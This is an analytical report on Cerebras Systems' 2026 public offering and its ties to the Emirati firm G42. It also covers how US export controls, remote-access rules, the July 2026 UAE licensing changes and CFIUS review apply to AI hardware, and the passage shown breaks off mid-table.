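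The banks managing the sale could buy another 4.5 million shares at the same price, less their discount. Sacra's *Cerebras Systems* puts the total raised at about $6.38 billion, which matches the sale of 34.5 million shares at $185. After the banks' fees, Cerebras would have received about $6.2 billion.

At that price, Cerebras's outstanding shares were worth about $41 billion, five times its valuation in the autumn of 2025. The $41 billion excludes employees' stock options and OpenAI's unexercised warrant.

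In hindsight, the delay was very profitable for existing shareholders. In December 2024, Cerebras estimated its shares were worth $30.56 each, so it would have had to sell about 26 million to raise $800 million. In 2026 it sold 34.5 million and raised eight times as much. It also avoided issuing 22.9 million shares to G42 at $14.66. But nobody could have counted on such a price in 2024, before the OpenAI contract and the private funding rounds that followed.

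### The gain behind the 2025 profit

The new filing showed total net income of $237.8 million for 2025, after a loss of $481.6 million the year before. Bloomberg Government gave the profit as $87.9 million, which is only the part that accounting rules assign to ordinary shareholders.

All of that profit came from the end of the G42 share agreement. When G42's right to buy expired on 15 April 2025, Cerebras removed the related liability from its books and recorded a gain of $363.3 million. The number of shares and the prices confirm that the whole amount belonged to G42:

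22,851,296 shares × ($30.56 − $14.66) = $363.3 million

The gain brought in no cash. It reversed a loss of the same size that Cerebras had recorded in 2024, when the estimated value of the promised shares rose. Cerebras reported a large loss in 2024 and a profit in 2025, but without the gains and losses on its share agreements, it would have lost about $80 million in 2024 and $126 million in 2025.

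### G42's remaining stake

The lapsed deal would have been very valuable to G42. The table shows what the 22.9 million shares would have been worth at later prices.

| Date | Price per share | Basis of the price | Value of 22.9M shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $14.66 | G42's agreed price | $335M |
| December 2024 | $30.56 | Cerebras's estimate | $698M |
| September–October 2025 | $36.23 | Private sale | $828M |
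| January–February 2026 | $89.02 | Private sale | $2.03B |
| May 2026 | $185.00 | Public offering | $4.23B |

G42 had until April 2025 to buy, for $335 million, stock that Cerebras had recently valued at more than twice that amount. Neither company has explained why the purchase did not go ahead. G42 may have feared a new review, because the withdrawal gave it no protection from one. Cerebras also had a reason to let the deadline pass, since it could now sell the shares to others for far more. The companies had discussed a new purchase agreement, but both would have had to sign it.

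Semafor reported in December 2025 that G42 was no longer listed as an investor, but a later encyclopedia entry lists it as having 3.5 million shares. The 2026 prospectus explains most of the discrepancy. That December, Cerebras issued G42 a warrant for 1,857,516 shares, which G42 exercised in January. It issued another for 1,655,975 shares in April 2026, which G42 exercised the same month. G42 paid about $35,000 for the combined 3,513,491 shares, which were worth $650 million at the offering price.

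The warrants may have been partly a consolation for the failed purchase, but Cerebras accounts for them as a customer discount.

The new shares made up about 1.6% of the company after the offering and carry no vote. They normally convert into voting stock only when G42 sells them. G42 had probably sold none of the first batch by 31 March 2026. Cerebras had 2,026,025 non-voting shares outstanding that day, which equals the number it had issued to G42 in January plus 168,509 it had sold to a data-center landlord. The agreements that stopped nearly all existing shareholders from selling expired no later than 9 November 2026, so G42 may have reduced its holding since then.

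It is less clear what happened to the roughly 1.4 million shares that G42 bought in 2021. Cerebras's shareholder list names only directors, senior executives and holders of more than 5%, so G42's absence does not mean it sold. The number of preferred shares from the 2021 funding round did not change during 2025, which suggests that Cerebras did not buy back G42's. If G42 sold them, the buyer was probably another investor. If it kept them, it owned about 4.9 million shares at the listing, a little over 2% of the company.

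Alpha Wave, another investor with Abu Dhabi ties, ended up with a larger stake than G42. It completed its $45 million purchase in September 2024, while CFIUS was still reviewing G42's. By March 2026, an Alpha Wave fund held 8.1 million Cerebras shares, more than twice what G42 received through its warrants. The fund's general partner is a joint venture between Alpha Wave Global and Sheikh Tahnoon's firm Lunate. After the offering, each of the fund's shares carried 20 votes.

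## Did export controls cover machines that stayed in the United States?

Export controls mostly did not cover machines that stayed in the United States. Cerebras needed a license to ship a machine to the UAE, but not to install one in California for an Emirati owner and let people in Abu Dhabi use it over a network. Cerebras had a license to send CS-2s to G42, but by September 2024 none of G42's orders had required it. Sanctions and limits on helping foreign weapons programs still applied, though the weapons rules depended on what Cerebras knew about its users. In November 2026 BIS began to control remote access, but its rule is aimed at data centers abroad and probably does not cover machines like those in Condor Galaxy.

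### The license Cerebras did not use

Cerebras disclosed the license in the *Risk Factors* section of its September 2024 prospectus. BIS had permitted Cerebras to export CS-2s to G42 in the UAE, re-export them there from another country, and transfer them within the UAE. Every system G42 had bought or ordered was in the United States or expected to go there, "which does not require an export license from BIS."

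The license covered only the CS-2. Cerebras did not mention a license for the CS-3, the model in Condor Galaxy 3, so it would presumably have needed a second one to send a CS-3 to Abu Dhabi. Cerebras did not give the license's date or conditions.

Even so, the license is evidence that Cerebras had reasons other than a lack of export permission for keeping CS-2s in the United States. BIS had approved G42 as a recipient in the UAE, where the US government has much less power over a machine than in California. The timing also supports this, since Cerebras and G42 announced Condor Galaxy 1 in July 2023, three months before BIS extended its chip rules to the UAE. They may have expected tighter rules, but they also had ordinary reasons to build in the United States, because G42 had little computing power at home and Cerebras wanted to run the machines itself.

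### How the October 2023 rules caught AI chips

BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, with China as the main target. According to the agency's later account in the Federal Register, the rule also covered transactions for supercomputers and with certain companies on the Entity List. The rule controlled a chip only if it was fast and could exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and extended the license requirement to many more countries.

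The 2023 rules do not name products. They use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip works on. Multiplying by it puts calculations at different bit lengths on one scale, because a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit calculations per second as 16-bit ones. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The rules count only dense operations, which excludes any the chip skips.

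Exporting a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more to the listed countries requires a license. A companion entry covers any computer that contains such a chip, including the CS-2.

Cerebras's engineers have published a dense figure for the CS-2, 7.5 petaFLOPS at 16 bits. That is 7,500 trillion operations per second:

7,500 × 16 = 120,000

The CS-2's processor is therefore at 25 times the threshold. Nvidia's H100 runs at about 1 petaFLOPS on dense data, which gives it a TPP of roughly 16,000.

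The rules also include a second test, which divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimeters. BIS added it to stop manufacturers from splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that would each fall below 4,800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is controlled if the result is 5.92 or more. The H100 scores about 20. The CS-2's processor is far more powerful, but it covers 46,225 square millimeters, so it scores only 2.6 and is controlled only under the first test.

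For the CS-3, Cerebras has published only a sparse speed of 125 petaFLOPS, or 125,000 teraFLOPS. Multiplying that by 16 gives 2 million, which is not a valid TPP because TPP is based on dense speed. The same calculation would give the CS-2 a score of 1 million instead of 120,000. If the CS-3's dense speed is twice the CS-2's, as its advertised speed is, its TPP is about 240,000. The CS-3 needs a license even if that estimate is far too high. A 16-bit chip reaches the 4,800 threshold at 0.3 petaFLOPS, which is less than a quarter of one percent of the CS-3's advertised speed.

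Whether the seller needs a license then depends on the destination. The 2023 rules applied to three Country Groups: D:1, which BIS uses for national-security controls; D:4, for countries that raise concerns about missile technology; and D:5, for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The UAE was in D:4.

For countries in group D:5, the license requirement also depended on where the buyer was headquartered. A Chinese company, for example, needed a license to receive a controlled chip at a site in France. BIS did not extend that test to companies from D:4 countries, such as G42. For G42 the requirement therefore depended on where the machine went, and a data center in Santa Clara was not an export destination.

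### What a foreign customer could do with a US machine

Export controls apply when an item leaves the United States, moves from one foreign country to another, or goes to a new user or a new use within a foreign country. Moving a computer between American sites is none of these, even if a foreign company pays for it.

Using the computer from abroad did not count as an export either. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest controls, traces this position to January 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to its export regulations. The agency confirmed this in 2014. It also held that a foreigner's use of software on an American server was not an export, provided the user could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

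A G42 engineer in Abu Dhabi could therefore upload training data to Condor Galaxy 1, run a job on it for several weeks and download the finished model. Shipping the same computer to Abu Dhabi would have required a license, even though the two arrangements work about equally well for training a model.

Unlike an owner, a remote user cannot take the processor apart to study it, resell it to someone in China or keep using it after the operator closes the account. But the operator cannot recall a model the user has already downloaded. In 2023 and 2024 BIS had no specific control on the weights of trained models, so in most cases the user needed no license to download a model abroad.

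### Which other rules still applied

The most important limits concerned weapons and foreign intelligence services. Even if nothing crosses a border, Americans and American companies need a license to knowingly support, among other things, foreign work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, on long-range missiles in D:4 countries, or for the military intelligence services of China, Russia and several other states. In May 2025 BIS warned cloud companies that training an AI model for a Chinese customer could fall under these limits. If Cerebras had known that someone was using Condor Galaxy to design long-range missiles for the UAE, it would have needed a license to keep supporting that work. Other work for the Emirati armed forces generally would not have required one, because BIS's broader restrictions on military users covered China and Russia but not the UAE.

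"Knowingly" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so Cerebras could not have protected itself by ignoring obvious warnings. But an operator who cannot tell what a job is for may not see any warnings, and G42 had signed up some of Condor Galaxy's users.

Sanctions are stricter because they cover services as well as goods. An American company may not rent computing time to a person or organization whose assets the Treasury has blocked, wherever the computer is. Cerebras told investors that it had controls to prevent unauthorized dealings with "embargoed or sanctioned countries". Such controls would not necessarily stop a Chinese user. China is under an arms embargo, but the United States has no general ban on trade with it, and most Chinese companies are not under Treasury sanctions.

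Gallagher had asked Commerce to consider adding G42 to the Entity List. A listing would have limited Condor Galaxy less than the debate over the company implied. It would have restricted shipments to Abu Dhabi, but it would not by itself have stopped Cerebras from building G42 another machine in Texas or running the existing ones. It might still have ended the relationship, since few banks or investors would want to be involved with a listed company.

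Export controls on technology applied wherever the machines were located. If Cerebras had emailed its processor design to engineers in Abu Dhabi, that would have been an export. US law also treats some transfers of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as exports. These controls protect the knowledge needed to build a Cerebras computer but do little to limit what a customer can do with one.

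### Attempts to close the gap

Since January 2024 the government and Congress have tried several ways of controlling cloud computing, model weights or both.

| Measure | Main requirement | Would it cover foreign use of a US machine? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer rule, January 2024 | Cloud companies identify foreign customers and report some AI training | Yes | Proposed, with no sign of a final rule |
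| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Licenses for chips worldwide and for some model weights | Only when certain weights left the country | Never enforced, and mostly repealed in November 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | BIS gains power to license remote use | Yes, if BIS wrote rules for it | Passed by the House and sent to a Senate committee |
| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | Cloud companies may report suspected misuse | Yes, but voluntarily | Introduced |
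| BIS remote-access rule, November 2026 | Licenses for chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies | Probably not | In force |

#### The cloud customer rule

The January 2024 proposal would have had the largest effect on Condor Galaxy. It would have required American cloud companies and their resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Cloud companies would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. Commerce could have restricted the accounts of particular foreign customers, or of users in particular countries. Cerebras warned investors that the rule could be costly and limit its customer base if it applied to the company.

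The government has not issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reports on AI training, but the identity checks rest on a 2021 order. By the summer of 2026 lawmakers were proposing a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse but not require them to, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, said adversaries should not be able to avoid export controls by "simply renting what they can't buy".

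#### The AI diffusion rule

In its last days, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and the first export control on model weights. The weights control covered unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It was the part of the rule that could have affected a machine in the United States, because a foreign customer would have needed a license to transfer such a model to its own country.

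The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was far more than the computation used to train any model known to have come from Condor Galaxy. Training the largest version of Jais 2 took about 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold, and its developers published the weights in any case. Even at their peak dense speed, Condor Galaxy 1 and 2 together would have needed more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

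In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations for the next 18 months, which left companies unsure which parts still applied. In November 2026, BIS removed most of it, including the control on model weights, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

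#### The Remote Access Security Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the source of BIS's powers, does not explicitly mention remote access, according to Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The Remote Access Security Act would add it, allowing BIS to require licenses for remote use of controlled items and punish violations, as it can for exports.

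A version of the bill from the previous session of the US Congress defined remote access "without regard to the physical location of the item", which would have included a computer in California. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) says the current House bill would likewise give BIS authority over remote access to items in the United States.

The Remote Access Security Act would not make every foreign cloud customer apply for a license. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the government would first have to determine that the use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security would then have to write the rules. G42's training of an Arabic language model might never have needed approval.

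The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In February, advocates urged Senate leaders to prioritize the bill in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026). It was still before Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

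#### The November 2026 rule

BIS then acted under its existing powers. Its rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a license if they know advanced chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. Data centers that are linked and work as one count together toward the 12 million. Data centers already serving such customers on that scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license.

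The limit equals 100 CS-2s, about 50 CS-3s or about 750 H100s when calculated from dense ratings. Condor Galaxy 1, with 64 CS-2s, comes to 7.7 million TPP. If an identical cluster stood in Malaysia, a Chinese company could rent all of it without reaching the limit. Two such clusters linked together would exceed it. Cerebras's advertised sparse figures, if used by mistake, would make 12 CS-2s appear sufficient to reach the limit.

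The Condor Galaxy machines seem to be outside the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, wrote that suppliers need a license for a data center "anywhere" that serves these customers on a large enough scale. But Morrison Foerster describes the legal trigger more narrowly, as an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer. Under BIS's regulations, an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country. A computer that Cerebras builds and installs in the United States involves none of the three. BIS (2026) also described the rule's target as arrangements "involving data centers in third countries."

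G42's own use would not have triggered the requirement either, even abroad, because it is headquartered in the UAE. The concern would have been Chinese companies among its cloud customers.

BIS probably framed the rule this way because its authority is limited. It attached a condition to the export of the chips rather than declaring that renting out a computer is an export, so the condition does not cover chips that stay in the United States. Oddly, a Chinese company that wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia now creates a licensing problem for the data center there, but apparently would not create one by renting the same number in Texas, unless another restriction applies.

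### Is it better to control use or location?

Supporters of controlling use argue that the government restricts AI chips because of what people can do with them, and that a trained model is equally useful to a foreign military whether it was trained in Abu Dhabi or Santa Clara. In their view, a rule based only on location leaves an obvious loophole. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that BIS needs clear authority over cloud computing and that the Senate's version of the bill defines cloud services too narrowly.

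BIS has already used export licenses to regulate remote access to AI chips. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a Chinese buyer of licensed AI chips must check its customers and block unauthorized remote access. Cerebras and G42 had no equivalent duty under the export rules for Condor Galaxy because they had not needed a license.

There is also a good case for restricting remote use of American data centers less than chip exports. When a machine is in the United States, American courts, police and regulators can demand its records, question its operator and order the operator to cut off a user without asking a foreign government for help. The machine is also much harder to smuggle. Once a machine is in Abu Dhabi, the United States depends on license conditions, inspections and the cooperation of the UAE. If Washington made remote use of American data centers as difficult as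 importing the chips, foreign customers would have less reason to use those data centers and more reason to build at home or buy from another country.

Licensing remote use would also be a large task. Customs officers can count chip shipments, but cloud customers can open an account, run a job and leave within hours. Most of them are doing ordinary commercial work, so a low threshold would require BIS to review many harmless applications. A high threshold would encourage users to divide large jobs among several providers to stay below it.

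Relying on the machines' location in the United States is easier to defend as a way to stop misuse than as a way to detect it. A court can order Cerebras to close an account on the day a problem is discovered. But if no one is required to identify the G42 customers using Cerebras's machines, officials might not learn of a dangerous customer until that customer's model has left the country.

For machines like Condor Galaxy, mandatory identity checks and reports on very large training jobs would therefore be a better first step than a license for every foreign user. They would use the one real advantage of keeping the hardware in the United States and place little burden on ordinary customers. BIS proposed roughly these requirements in January 2024. It could then require licenses only for users from countries such as China, modeled on the November 2026 rule, but Congress would probably have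 to pass the Remote Access Security Act before BIS could safely apply them to data centers in the United States.

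## On what terms can G42 now receive US AI hardware in the UAE?

Since 10 July 2026, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have been allowed to receive advanced American AI chips and computers in the UAE without an export license. BIS set no limit on the quantity. The permission expires on 6 April 2027, and the two companies will have to apply for approval again unless they have become American by then. It covers Cerebras's machines as well as Nvidia's chips, but it does not clearly cover MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that now buys far more from Cerebras than G42 does.

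### What BIS changed in July

In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which are for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. It added the UAE to A:5, alongside long-standing US allies. This made many sensitive goods, including some military items and satellites, eligible for License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a standing permission that replaces individual licenses. In the UAE, only government agencies and companies that BIS has approved can use it.

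The UAE's change of Country Group "does not by itself free up AI chip exports", according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*. BIS had been applying its chip controls to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so taking the UAE out of D:4 could have ended the license requirement for every buyer in the country. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE specifically. Exporters still need a license unless the company taking delivery and all end users are on a new list of approved recipients.

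The list includes UAE government agencies, among them the defense ministry and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies. It also names eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and Core42 are the only Emirati companies on it.

G42 and Core42 have narrower terms than the American companies. They can receive AI hardware but cannot use STA for other goods, such as thermal cameras for guarding a data center. BIS approved the American companies' subsidiaries automatically, but G42's entry names only one affiliate, G42 Cloud Technology. It does not include Khazna, which operates G42's data centers, or Inception, which helped develop Jais. The American companies' approval also has no end date.

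MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, is not on the list and still needs licenses. BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX for chips and servers going to the UAE. It did not explain why it singled out MGX. This is weaker than G42's permission because BIS can still examine each MGX application and attach conditions.

### What G42 must do, and until when

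BIS attached few conditions to G42's permission. It set no security standard for the data centers that will house the hardware, and it did not require G42 to report who uses them. BIS mentions record-keeping and filing duties, but these apply to shipments under licenses and license exceptions, which G42 no longer needs for AI hardware.

Approval does not override the older rules on end uses and end users, so an exporter still needs a license if, for example, it knows that a computer will help someone build nuclear weapons. G42 also cannot freely pass its chips to another Emirati company, because the exemption depends on every end user being approved. Diversion is therefore still illegal, but BIS has given up the chance to examine each sale in advance and make its approval conditional on safeguards.

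The UAE's removal from D:4 also lifted the restriction on American support for long-range missile work in the UAE. That restriction had applied even to machines in California. The limits on support for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons remain.

G42's permission lasts 270 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. BIS can change the end date by issuing a notice. Unless it does, G42 and Core42 can keep their status after 6 April only by becoming "U.S. companies", a term the rule leaves undefined, or by using the application procedure open to any company in the UAE. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide on an application, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The procedure does not require consulting the Defense Department, which normally has a say in export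 licensing. Some Defense Department officials had doubted that G42 would break completely with China.

### From the 2025 agreement to license-free access

The July rule followed more than a year of slow approvals. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments signed an agreement on AI. They published few details, and Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* suggested that Washington might not yet have settled some of them. According to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*, a newsletter written with AI assistance, the agreement reportedly let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, including 100,000 for G42. The UAE agreed to invest as much in the United States as it invests in AI infrastructure in the region.

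Most of the chips were for a campus in Abu Dhabi that G42 is building with American partners, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle. The campus is planned to cover ten square miles and draw five gigawatts of power, which would make it the largest group of AI data centers outside the United States. The builders planned to open the first 250 megawatts, a twentieth of the total, in 2026.

The first approval for G42 covered about a third of the chips it had hoped to receive each year. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Saudi Arabia's AI company, Humain, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center. At that rate, the opening stage of the campus would need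 about 87,500 chips and the full five gigawatts about 1.75 million. Filling the full campus would take three and a half years even if it received the UAE's entire reported quota.

The Commerce Department made the November sales subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not detail publicly. It reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said the first batch of chips reached the country six months later, in May 2026, but did not say how many it contained. Disputes within the US government had delayed the rest.

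By then the United States was at war with Iran, and BIS cited the war prominently in its reasons for the July rule. It wrote that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli campaign that began in February, but did not explain that role. It also cited decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and Emirati investments of more than $1 trillion in the American economy.

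Those are reasons to reward an ally, but they have little to do with whether AI chips are safe in the UAE. BIS argues more relevantly that the country has become a regional leader in controlling exports of sensitive goods, and that an American export-control officer stationed there works with the local authorities. But BIS still requires licenses for Emirati companies that are not on its list, so it evidently did not consider national controls sufficient on their own for AI chips.

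### Which Cerebras customers can benefit

BIS defined the goods in the July rule by their classification on its control list, not by manufacturer, so Cerebras can now send the CS-2, and almost certainly the CS-3, to G42 in Abu Dhabi without a license.

Whether Cerebras can ship to others in the UAE depends on who will receive and use the machine.

| Recipient in the UAE | Can it receive a Cerebras computer without a license? | End date |
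|---|---|---|
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027 |
| OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft | Yes | None |
| UAE government agencies | Yes | None |
| MBZUAI | Only if it counts as a government agency | – |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to favor its applications | – |
| Cerebras, for a data center of its own | No, unless BIS approves it | – |

MBZUAI is the most important uncertain case because it was still Cerebras's largest customer in early 2026. BIS did not name the university, and it excluded state-owned corporations and organizations that only receive government grants. If MBZUAI is either of these, Cerebras still needs a license to ship to it. The university could use a machine owned by G42, but BIS might regard it as an unapproved end user if it did so on G42's premises. Remote use would be easier to defend, since BIS has long held that using a computer over a network is not an export.

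Cerebras is not on the list either. It operated Condor Galaxy 1 in California for G42, and it could presumably do the same in Abu Dhabi if G42 took delivery of the hardware. If Cerebras wanted to open its own cloud data center there, it would have to ask BIS for approval or apply for a license.

Cerebras may benefit more from the terms for the named American companies than from those for G42. OpenAI, a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus, has agreed to buy more than $20 billion of computing capacity from Cerebras. If OpenAI wanted some of that capacity in the UAE, Cerebras could ship the machines there with no license and no deadline. The same terms apply to Amazon and Microsoft.

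It is unclear whether Cerebras has sent any machines to the UAE. G42's orders up to September 2024 were all for machines in the United States. That month MBZUAI agreed to buy $350 million of systems as part of G42's $1.43 billion commitment, according to *كيف حول الاستثمار الإماراتي شركة خاسرة إلى جوهرة تكنولوجية في أمريكا؟* (2026), the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's account of Cerebras's filings. In its quarterly report for early 2026, Cerebras lists keeping G42 and MBZUAI as customers among its expectations that may not be met.

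Cerebras also has practical reasons not to hurry. It has been renting computing capacity because it does not have enough of its own, and OpenAI can cancel if deliveries are late. Sending a machine to Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for those contracts, and G42's engineers can already train models on Condor Galaxy remotely.

The war has also weakened the case for building data centers in the Gulf. Iranian drones and missiles struck data centers in Bahrain and the UAE, and Just Security reported in early August that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since March. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened the Abu Dhabi campus in a video. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. Just Security calculated that a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States if the war delayed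 construction by six months, raised building costs (excluding the computers) by 10% and added a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of the investment.

### Does the rule make American technology safer?

Supporters of the rule argue that the UAE will buy AI hardware from someone, and that the United States has more influence if it is the supplier. The Trump administration has argued since 2025 that blanket restrictions push allies and emerging markets toward Chinese suppliers, according to Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has defended the UAE's new status as good for AI security. A company that relies on American chips has a strong reason to keep its American suppliers and regulators satisfied, especially while Washington can still refuse the next shipment. Washington keeps some of that leverage because G42's permission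 is short-lived.

Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who had praised G42's chip-monitoring project, used Cerebras as an argument for Emirati investment. He told members of Congress that the Emiratis had brought the company back almost from the dead, Al Bayan reported, and called it one of the jewels of American technology. Cerebras's accounts largely support him. In May 2024, G42 paid Cerebras $300 million in advance, which Cerebras set aside for suppliers who would help make G42's machines. That payment made up nearly all of the $311 million in cash that Cerebras's operations brought in during the first half of the year. But G42 was paying for computers that would stay in the United States, so while its orders show how Emirati money can help an American manufacturer, they provide little support for sending the hardware to Abu Dhabi.

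Critics fear above all that China will benefit. A source told Reuters in early 2025 that organized smugglers had moved AI chips to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. Huawei and the Chinese cloud company Alibaba Cloud also operate in the UAE. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that in November 2026 BIS extended its license requirement to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. BIS did not add the UAE, though most Emirati companies already needed licenses. G42 and Core42, the two that do not need them, are planning some of the largest data centers in the region.

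A Chinese company could also use these chips without smuggling them, by renting time on them. Just Security points out that the US had used export license terms to limit Chinese remote access to data centers in the UAE, and that the July rule removed those limits along with the licenses. It adds that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return.

Four months later BIS filled part of that gap with its rule on foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule does not cover smaller rentals. Johnson quotes a requirement that data centers perform "robust due diligence on their customers". The rule probably applies to G42, because BIS stated in July that approved recipients must still obey restrictions based on who will use an item.

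G42 can buy as much US AI hardware as it likes, but only for the UAE and only until April unless BIS extends the permission, so Just Security's description of its access as "near-unfettered" is too strong. The critics' concerns about oversight are better supported. Under the November 2025 licenses, the Commerce Department could demand reports and security measures from G42. After July, oversight depended much more on voluntary promises from G42 and its American partners.

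Some critics also question the administration's motives. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attacked the decision and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it, according to a CNBC report carried in ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, a stablecoin issued by World Liberty Financial, a company tied to the Trump family. A stablecoin is a digital token designed to stay worth a fixed amount, here one dollar. Issuers usually invest the dollars they receive for such tokens and keep the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

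Critics also point to Sheikh Tahnoon's stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Just Security values the stake at half a billion dollars and notes that the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy, helped found the business.

None of this shows that anyone traded chips for money. The administration had other reasons to help the UAE, including the war and the promised investments. Still, officials decided in favor of companies whose owners or managers had done business with the president's family, and they gave no reason for the promise to MGX. Warren's request for testimony is reasonable because Congress cannot judge the motive from the published rule.

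### Will G42 become an American company?

According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised to turn G42 into an American company with mostly American owners. This would give the US government more legal power over G42, and the promise appears to be the main thing Washington got in exchange for the new terms.

G42 began to look for investors soon after BIS issued the rule. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to Americans. On 3 September, Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that G42 was in exploratory talks with potential investors to raise billions of dollars. There was no public sign of a completed sale by early December, four months before the deadline. BIS had not moved the deadline by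 late August, when CustomsMobile last checked its copy of the regulations.

Raising billions would not necessarily make G42 mostly American. If it issues new shares, the buyers' stake is:

new investors' share = money raised ÷ (value of the company beforehand + money raised)

If G42 were worth $30 billion, for example, and raised $5 billion, the new investors would own about 14%. To reach a majority through new shares alone, they would have to invest more than $30 billion. The stakes that Microsoft, Silver Lake and other Americans already hold would reduce that sum, but Sheikh Tahnoon, Mubadala or other Emirati owners would probably still have to sell a large part of their shares.

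Majority American ownership would not determine who runs G42 either. G42 could create a class of shares with extra votes, as Cerebras did, and sell most of its stock to Americans while Sheikh Tahnoon kept control. It could also move its headquarters to the United States without changing its owners much. BIS left room for either arrangement by not defining a "U.S. company".

CFIUS looks at who controls an investor, so it could still treat an American-registered G42 as foreign if Sheikh Tahnoon had the power to make the company's important decisions. G42 could then receive Cerebras machines in Abu Dhabi as an American company and still face a national-security review if it tried to buy a large stake in Cerebras.

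## Should a dominant foreign customer be screened like a foreign owner?

A dominant foreign customer can have more influence over an American company than a small shareholder, but reviewing every large foreign order would probably do more harm than good. A better rule would let CFIUS review any share purchase by a foreign investor that is also a major customer, even if the shares carry no special rights. The original bill for the 2018 CFIUS reform contained such a rule, but Congress left it out of the final law.

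CFIUS can review a stake of a few percent, even without a vote or board seat, if the investor gets access to unpublished technical information. It has no such power over a supply contract, even one that brings in more than four-fifths of a company's revenue. In July 2024, the month Cerebras and G42 notified CFIUS of G42's $335 million share purchase, G42 placed an order worth $178.7 million, Al Bayan reported. The order was more than twice Cerebras's 2023 revenue and did not need CFIUS approval. The committee got the companies to change their supply agreement only because G42 also wanted shares.

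### What a dominant customer can do

The table compares a customer that provides most of a company's revenue and an investor that owns a few percent of the company and has no special rights.

| Area | Dominant customer | Small shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| Product plans | Can make its orders depend on the features or services it wants | Can make suggestions |
| Delivery | Can reserve production by contract or by paying early | Has no claim on the products |
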